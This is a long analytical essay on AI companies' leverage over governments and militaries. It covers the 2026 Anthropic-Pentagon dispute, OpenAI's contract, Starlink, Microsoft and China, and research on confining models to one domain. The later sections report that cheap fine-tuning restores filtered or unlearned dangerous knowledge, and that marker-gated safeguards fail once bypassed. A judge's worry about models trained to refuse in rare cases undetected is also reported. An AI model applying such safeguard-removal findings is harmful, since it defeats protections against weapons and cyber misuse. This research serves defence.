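Other technology companies have openly used their products for political campaigns. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress to oppose a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app. The calls overwhelmed some offices, but the House passed the bill within a week by 352 votes to 65. A large audience doesn't guarantee political success, at least when everyone can see who is behind the message.

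The strongest evidence that AI companies turn money and reach into political influence concerns their access to rule-making. Legislators and heads of government listen to these companies largely because of what they have built, and the European case comes close to linking a company's request to a legal text. Some of this influence is legitimate advice, and the evidence doesn't show how much goes beyond that. Campaign spending is better documented, but the records mainly show attempts to gain influence. If Congress passes no major AI law in the next two years, Leading the Future may claim the credit, but the Senate's 60-vote rule might have caused the same deadlock without the group's spending.

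## Who decides when AI suppliers and armed forces disagree

Records of lobbying and campaign spending seldom show who got what they wanted. A dispute over a military contract can leave better evidence, because it may end in court, where both sides have to produce emails and sworn statements. The best-documented example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Three shorter cases come from Ukraine, Israel and China. In each case, it helps to ask what the company and the government each controlled, what each did and who got its way.

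### A contract with two exceptions

Rita Lin, a federal judge, set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company obtained clearance for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms let the Pentagon use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses its targets and fires without a human decision.

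In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

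Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and to surveillance on different grounds. Its objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, so a better model might remove the objection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers. Analysts could never read all of these records, but a model could turn them into a file on each person. Two civil-liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), made a similar argument to the appeals court in support of Anthropic.

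Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could ban these uses in a contract, and so have a say in what counted as a breach, than about what the military would do.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. According to the Northern District of California, he added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national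 security, while the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, but accepted that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. His Truth Social post gave departments such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

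The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began dropping Claude within days. The Pentagon produced its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was the first time the government had publicly given an American company this designation, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on their draft contract.

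The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Anthropic told customers in Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. But more than a hundred corporate customers had already contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, whereas the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times that amount, so most of the government's leverage came from its influence over Anthropic's other customers.

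### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes with different routes of appeal. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Anthropic didn't fit this description, and that the government had punished it for criticising official policy and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand.

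The technical evidence in the Northern District of California went heavily against the Pentagon. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic delivers a finished model that runs on systems it can't access, so it can't see what the military asks Claude, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and the cloud provider must both test a new version before it replaces the old one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

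The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in its decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

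The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that it was aimed at malicious conduct. Judge Gregory Katsas answered for the majority that training a model to refuse tasks manipulates its design, whatever the reason, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. He reached this conclusion even though he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

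Katsas also looked further ahead than Lin. At the May hearing, he said everyone knew the military would need a new model within three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic can't alter a model it has delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse more. Military testers might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, much as they might miss the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains models for a military. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

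The two rulings conflict more over the government's motive than over the statutes, which Congress worded differently. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Each explanation fits a different part of what the government did. The contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, since a ministry that can't get a term it considers essential has an ordinary reason to buy elsewhere. It can't explain an order to civilian agencies that had no quarrel with Anthropic, or a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

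### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may still buy Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

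The government kept using Claude after calling Anthropic a danger. In April the model was being used in the war with Iran, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports that officials and contractors could still use it because the administration was complying with Lin's injunction. The six-month phase-out also allowed some continued use, so the wartime use doesn't prove that the Pentagon was unable to stop using Claude.

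On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding faults in software. Ten days later Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials, and news reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California described the National Security Agency as already deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Department of War, whose head had permanently banned Anthropic as a supplier. The model's new capability had apparently led the agency to return to Anthropic despite the ban.

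Neither side fully got its way. The Pentagon avoided Anthropic's conditions and, so far, has won the right to exclude the company, but it did not get Claude for all lawful uses. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost its place as a military supplier.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which OpenAI published on 28 February, gives some of the terms. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Critics, including some OpenAI staff, thought the terms too weak on surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, and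 requires a separate agreement before intelligence agencies such as the NSA can use the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The amended surveillance terms in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon come close to what Anthropic had wanted. The limit on weapons is looser because it depends on Pentagon policy, which a Secretary of War can rewrite. OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the two signed it, but it has published only extracts, so outsiders can't confirm this.

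OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controls, with its own security-cleared engineers involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was judging a competitor's contract. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more practical control over a model in military use than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon apparently let OpenAI have nearly the same power that it had wrongly accused Anthropic of holding. OpenAI had an advantage because it had accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose.

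### Whose decision it should be

According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon's position is that it, not a private company, must determine what its AI tools can safely do. This position has democratic force because Americans elect the president and the Congress that makes the laws of war binding on him, but they didn't elect Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to fight under differing private rules that voters never saw and couldn't change.

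Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. A rule against autonomous weapons is hard to apply to a missile defence system that must fire within seconds. Michael said Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone to ask for an exception, which would be too slow in such a case. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

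Anthropic could answer that it had decided only what it would sell, and had never claimed a right to decide how the military fights. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer stopped selling its products for use in executions, which remained legal in many states, but those states could still look for other drugs or methods. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where a product fails, and Anthropic had supported classified military work since June 2024.

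"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government is the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls under a secret interpretation of the law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme. A supplier that had refused to help would have been right about the law, but a supplier that refuses in another case could be wrong.

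These arguments are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere, because it can then decide how to fight while the supplier decides whether to take part. Hegseth weakened his own complaint about a veto when he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But the complaint had some substance in the short run, because Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. That did not justify Hegseth's threat to the company's unrelated business. Walzer's rule would condemn the threat as a conversion by the state.

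The government has a better claim than an AI supplier to make the final decision about lawful military operations. That claim supports finding another supplier, or asking Congress for the power to compel the current one, which would at least require a public vote. It gives much less support for labeling a company a security risk when the company had disclosed its conditions and offered to leave.

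### A satellite network at war

SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to communicate and to operate drones. SpaceX could immediately change where the service worked. Ukraine had little leverage over SpaceX because it couldn't regulate an American company and foreign donors paid for much of the service.

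In September 2022 Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet. Elon Musk refused, and later said that SpaceX would otherwise have been complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, but later corrected this to say that it had never been on. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022, which SpaceX disputed. Even if that report is wrong, a businessman had decided whether an army at war could carry out an attack. He may have been right about the risk of escalation, but neither Ukrainian nor American voters had given him the authority to make that decision.

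The US government had far more to offer SpaceX, which earns a great deal from military launches. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine. The contract made Ukraine's access more secure, though SpaceX still controlled the network. In February 2026 the company used the same control in Ukraine's favour when it worked with the country's defence ministry to cut off unregistered terminals that Russian units had been using.

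### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

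Microsoft could close the unit's accounts at any time, but it knew little about what was in them. Smith said the review had relied on Microsoft's business records because the company doesn't read customers' data. It had taken journalists with sources inside the unit to discover what the unit was doing. Microsoft's employees had also been protesting for months about its work for the Israeli military.

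The unit controlled the recordings, and according to *The Guardian*, it moved them out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft therefore ended its own part in the surveillance but probably not the surveillance itself. It also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which limited how much the decision hurt either side.

### China's willing suppliers

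Xi Jinping made *military-civil fusion* a national strategy in 2015. The policy aims to remove barriers between China's civilian economy and its armed forces, so that the military can use commercial technology and companies can profit from military research. Chinese companies hold much of the country's AI expertise, but the Communist Party controls the courts, the regulators and much of the finance that these companies depend on, and the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

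Chinese military contracts suggest that the state seldom needs to compel suppliers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The biggest winners were mostly state-owned defence groups and research institutes with military ties, but 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were what the study calls non-traditional vendors, mostly young firms that reported no state ownership. Winners averaged fewer than two notices each, so few suppliers could have had much bargaining power.

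The study covers only contracts that the military chose to publish, and the number of notices gives little idea of what the contracts were worth. It also can't show whether any company wanted to refuse. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have publicly turned down military work on principle, but a company that refused privately would have every reason to keep quiet. Developers of open-weight models may not get the chance to refuse, because anyone can download their models. Reuters found in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, which releases its models this way.

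### How dependence builds up

| Dispute | The company controlled | The government controlled | What each did | Who got its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Future models, but not those already delivered | Contracts, security labels and influence over other customers | Anthropic refused two uses; the Pentagon excluded it | Each in part |
| SpaceX and Ukraine, 2022 | Live coverage, area by area | Little that SpaceX needed | Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea; Musk refused | The company |
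| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | The unit's cloud accounts | Its own data and a choice of other clouds | Microsoft cut off some services; the unit moved its data | Probably both |
| Chinese firms and their military | Commercial AI expertise | Courts, regulators and much finance | Firms competed for contracts | The state, as far as the record shows |

An army comes to depend on an AI supplier much as a business does, as its software and its staff's habits adapt to one model. Its contractors also build products on the model, which they may have to redesign if the model is removed. Some of this work is easy to switch to another model. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract soon after Trump's order. Other systems are harder to change, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude from all of its own.

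Switching suppliers takes longer on classified networks. A hospital can try another model in an afternoon, but an army can use only suppliers that have passed security checks, which took 18 months in Anthropic's case. A classified programme may therefore have only one model available even when the market has five excellent ones. Approving a second supplier before it seems necessary costs money, but it is probably the cheapest way for an army to avoid depending on one.

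The cost to an army of losing its supplier is roughly

value lost per month × months without a replacement + cost of switching

Suppose a military command would lose $10 million worth of work a month without its supplier's model, and would need six months to install another and $20 million for retraining. Breaking with the supplier would cost the command $80 million. If the supplier would lose $50 million in profit, the break would hurt the command more. An approved second supplier that could take over in one month would cut the command's loss to $30 million, and the break would then hurt the first supplier more. These figures are invented, and in a war the monthly loss could be far larger and hard to express in money.

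How long a military goes without a replacement also depends on who runs the system. SpaceX and Microsoft operated live services, so they could withdraw them immediately. Anthropic had delivered a copy that would keep working even if the company objected, so the Pentagon could use it while looking for a successor. The copy protects the Pentagon less as it falls behind newer models, so Katsas was right to care about the next model.

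A supplier is in the strongest position when it runs the service itself, has no approved rival and faces a customer that needs the service urgently. All three conditions held for SpaceX in Ukraine in 2022. A customer is in the strongest position when it holds its own copy of the model, has other suppliers ready and can wait. Jurisdiction can outweigh all of these factors. The American and Chinese governments can put pressure on a domestic supplier through its other business, whereas Ukraine could only ask SpaceX for help.

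### The disagreements nobody sees

These cases are a biased sample, because a disagreement becomes public only if neither side backs down. When one side is clearly stronger, the other will usually back down in private. Leicht's account of developers complying with requests that have no legal basis suggests that some in the United States already do this. A general who drops a plan because a supplier might object would also leave no record. A few public disputes can show how power works when a company and a government clash, and that either can win, but not how often each does.

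In these cases, rivals could match any AI developer's lead within months. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it. If one company had a model that nobody could equal for two years, the armed forces would have no equivalent replacement during that time, and retraining or early approval wouldn't shorten the wait. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is limited evidence of how a government might behave in that position, because OpenAI had comparable models within months. The government would also have much stronger reasons to take control of such a company, so a long lead could intensify the struggle without settling who would win.

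## Whether a general-purpose model can be confined to one domain

Training adjusts a general-purpose model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. The model then uses the same parameters for every task. A model that writes billing software and plans a supermarket's deliveries can also search a bank's software for flaws or plan an army's supplies, unless something prevents it. If developers could separate these abilities, a company could sell a model that did office work very well but was useless in a war, and the company's commercial lead would give it much less military influence.

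A developer could try to confine a model to one domain by restricting its training data, changing the model itself, limiting each customer's access, or setting terms in the contract. How well each of these works depends partly on where a dangerous ability comes from.

### An ability that came with better programming

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, only to selected technology and security companies because it feared what the model could do to other people's software (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests of the model's ability to write *exploits*, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox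 browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training also set it to work overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders can't verify this because they can't inspect the training data, but other reported results fit their account. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, reports that Mythos Preview also had the highest scores of any model on a variety of ordinary programming tests. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, describes a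 striking leap on many benchmarks.

The model also found flaws that nobody had known about, which it can't have memorised. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could trigger it only by combining two small mistakes in the code with a number that overflowed its storage space and changed sign. Finding it required an understanding of the code rather than secret knowledge, so removing documents about that flaw from the training data could not have prevented the discovery.

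The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

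Such a jump could come from a modest general improvement rather than special training, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³². At *p* = 0.90 it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, and at *p* = 0.96 about 27 per cent. Real attempts are more forgiving because a model can retry a step, but slightly more reliable programming could still produce an ability that earlier models seemed to lack.

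Similar growth rates also suggest that skill at hacking largely follows skill at programming, though the two could grow together for separate reasons. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of security tasks models can complete reliably doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. The institute compares this with METR's results for software engineering in general, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

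Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). This lead was in writing exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, since Anthropic's partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So the ability to find flaws had probably spread through ordinary models before any company thought of restricting it.

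### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A model can't easily reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team had an AI model list warning terms and checked every training document for them. About 92 per cent passed. The stricter of the team's two filters discarded all the rest. The milder one did the same for most of the data, but in the final stage of training it sent suspect documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. At that stage the milder filter discarded about 5 per cent of documents, against 9 per cent for the strict filter. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

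The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one version of the biology test. To test whether the effect would last, the researchers trained the models further, or *fine-tuned* them, on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

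Filtering kept the models from learning the facts, but they could still answer well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of what it had not learned, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search engine directly. The test measured knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

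Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a ten-thousand-step attack of this kind would cost only about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already had suitable text. Their experiments used specialised models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations.

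Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained only 36 per cent of the usual improvement on viral proteins but 99 per cent of it on other proteins. If this holds for much larger models, filtering may suit frontier companies better than it appears from the small experiments. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 for the largest model. This further training took less than half a per cent of the computing that Maiwald and colleagues had originally used to train the model, by the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

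Only someone who has a model's parameters can retrain it freely. Filtering therefore protects an open-weight model poorly against a determined user. It works better for a company that keeps its parameters private and controls what customers can do with them, though it hardly restrains the company itself. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. They argue that a developer could train the missing content back in fairly efficiently, but they expected this to remain quite expensive for an adversary. The protein results make that expectation doubtful for small models.

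### Switching off part of a model

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training. This is cheaper than training again, and one method, circuit breaking, matched filtering on some of the tests in *Deep Ignorance*. But the knowledge usually seems to remain in the parameters and is only harder to reach. Maiwald and colleagues conclude from earlier research that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can restore it at negligible cost. A user may even undo the removal by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

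Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the separation into the model's structure before training begins. They add small modules to each layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for a company's private code. For an input *x*, the layer calculates

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cybersecurity(*x*) + *m*₃ × nuclear physics(*x*) + *m*₄ × Lisp(*x*)

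where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In training, a text on virology always changes the virology module but changes the core only about half the time, so the specialised knowledge collects mainly in the module. The developer can then turn a module off for customers who shouldn't have it. Four switches allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run, whereas filtering would require 16 separate runs.

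The modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But in a smaller test on children's stories, the removal was incomplete. With the module for one topic off, the model still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61 per cent of its training. Roland and colleagues also used only half a million tokens of further training to test whether the knowledge could be recovered, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it.

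The experiment doesn't show whether turning off the cybersecurity module would stop a model from breaking into computer systems. It measured how well the model predicted the text of security research papers, and the model's core had also learned from a large collection of general code. Turning off the module would probably not have stopped Mythos Preview from finding the flaw in OpenBSD.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves the knowledge in the model. It trains the model to answer dangerous questions only after a special marker that the provider's software inserts, and to refuse if a user types the marker into a request. This preserves the benefits for trusted users, but the safeguard fails if anyone bypasses the marker. With both methods, the provider controls whether the knowledge is available.

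### One model, several levels of access

In 2026 companies limited what a model could be used for mainly by selling it with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the same model as its publicly available Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI likewise restricts the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. The public and restricted versions have the same skills, and software around the model and the company's checks on its customers limit who can use them.

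With Fable 5, the version before 5.1, the software detected some high-risk questions about security and biology and sent them to an older model. Anthropic's head of product for research told Axios that this was deliberately cautious and would catch some legitimate work too. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because a defender testing a company's network may type the same request as an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of attackers but also stops 1 per cent of everyone else. It would block about 100 honest requests for every attack it stopped. False alarms like these are why companies check who the customer is as well as what the customer asks.

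In October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three levels of access for security work, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level. Organisations must describe their work and meet security requirements that rise with the level. By default the company also keeps usage records to look for abuse. Vetting and monitoring can stop a careless or dishonest customer, which neither filtering nor a module can do once a capability is switched on.

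Access controls can't stop a rival from releasing a similar model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 for Mythos Preview. The gap was probably wider than those results suggested. The institute's May update credited GPT-5.5 with 3 successes and a newer version of Mythos Preview with 6, and Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead of the trend. One company's restrictions may therefore delay wider access by months, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software. The restrictions can't contain hacking skill for long unless the other leading developers adopt similar ones and open-weight models stay behind.

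### What only a contract can express

Some boundaries depend on the purpose of the work, which a model often can't detect. A model that arranges records of someone's movements into a timeline does the same work whether police are looking for a missing hiker or a ministry is watching a journalist. A contract can permit the first use and forbid the second. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to customers with special access to its security functions, and the company may narrow or withdraw that access.

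Enforcing a contract is harder, because a company has to learn of a breach before it can act, and Anthropic and Microsoft could see little of what their military customers were doing. A separate government version doesn't necessarily confine a model either. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed more military uses than its commercial terms did, including offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic is more cautious in its programme for security professionals. It considers the risk that someone will pass a capability on, or that a government will compel a customer to share its access, and it takes particular care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria address the boundary between commerce and force, but the company set them itself and could change them.

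### Which abilities come apart

These results suggest that developers can usually separate specialised knowledge when it appears in recognisable documents and few other tasks need it. General skills seem much harder to separate, because useful work in every domain relies on them. A company could probably leave virology out of an office assistant without annoying many customers, but an assistant that couldn't program or plan would lose most of its value.

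The protein experiments partly test this pattern, and they found specialised knowledge to be less uniform than it implies. For the largest model, nearly all the clear damage to mutation predictions was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Filtering also harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. Maiwald and colleagues think this is consistent with some kinds of prediction carrying over more easily from other proteins. If so, a model can work out some of the knowledge in even a narrow subject from what it learned elsewhere.

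The Lisp module fits the pattern even though programming is supposed to be inseparable, because Lisp is one rare language and the core had learned to program from the others. The experiment separated knowledge of particular code from the general skill of writing code. An army could use the same method to keep its own software out of a commercial model, which would be worth doing, but not to make the model incapable of attacking software.

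No experiment discussed here tried to remove planning or persuasion from a model. A military operations officer and a supermarket manager both have to move goods in the right order with too few lorries, so a model trained to help the manager would learn much of what the officer needs. Persuasion may overlap with civilian uses in the same way, because the long, fast replies that helped AI models beat skilled debaters also make them good at explaining things. A company could still limit how the model is used, for instance by making it refuse to campaign.

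A good test of the pattern would be to train two frontier models that are identical except that one sees no material on computer security, and compare how often each writes a working exploit. If the filtered model failed to write exploits but still programmed well, developers would have more reason to hope that they could separate hacking from other software work. The experiment would be expensive, and deciding which documents to remove would be difficult because security is so much a part of good programming.

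### A shared tool and separate authority

Even if no one ever learns to separate these skills, Walzer's argument would still hold, because his rule limits what people may command with the goods they hold, not which tools they use. Judges, generals and advertisers all write in the same language, and this gives none of them authority over the others. A hospital and an army could likewise run the same model while doctors decided how to treat patients and commanders decided how to fight.

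Even if each model could be confined to one domain, a single company could still hold authority over many institutions. It could train ten models, each useless outside its own domain, and keep the right to withdraw or alter any of them at will. A hospital using one model and an army using another would then both depend on the same directors.

The comparison with language fails in one respect, because a model has an owner who may be able to read what its users write, change how it responds, or stop supplying it. Authority is separate only to the extent that the institution using the model holds these powers itself. The Pentagon came fairly close to holding them with its own copy of Claude, while office workers used a model with largely the same skills on servers that Anthropic controlled. Even so, Anthropic had chosen in training what the Pentagon's copy would refuse to do. Stevens and colleagues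 deny that technology is ever just an inert instrument, and a model whose maker has chosen its refusals is a good example of technology that is more than that.

*Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil* (Demichelis, 2022) raises a more radical objection, that machine learning undermines the separation of domains from the beginning, whoever is in charge. A learning system uses whatever patterns improve its predictions, whether or not those facts ought to count. A lender's system might find that people who play video games all day repay less reliably, and an insurer's might set prices by the number of steps on a customer's watch. Something from one part of a person's life then determines what they get in another. Making the system more accurate doesn't solve this, because an accurate correlation can still be an unfair reason. An applicant who loses a job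 to someone with a healthier diet has a legitimate complaint even if healthy eaters do work better.

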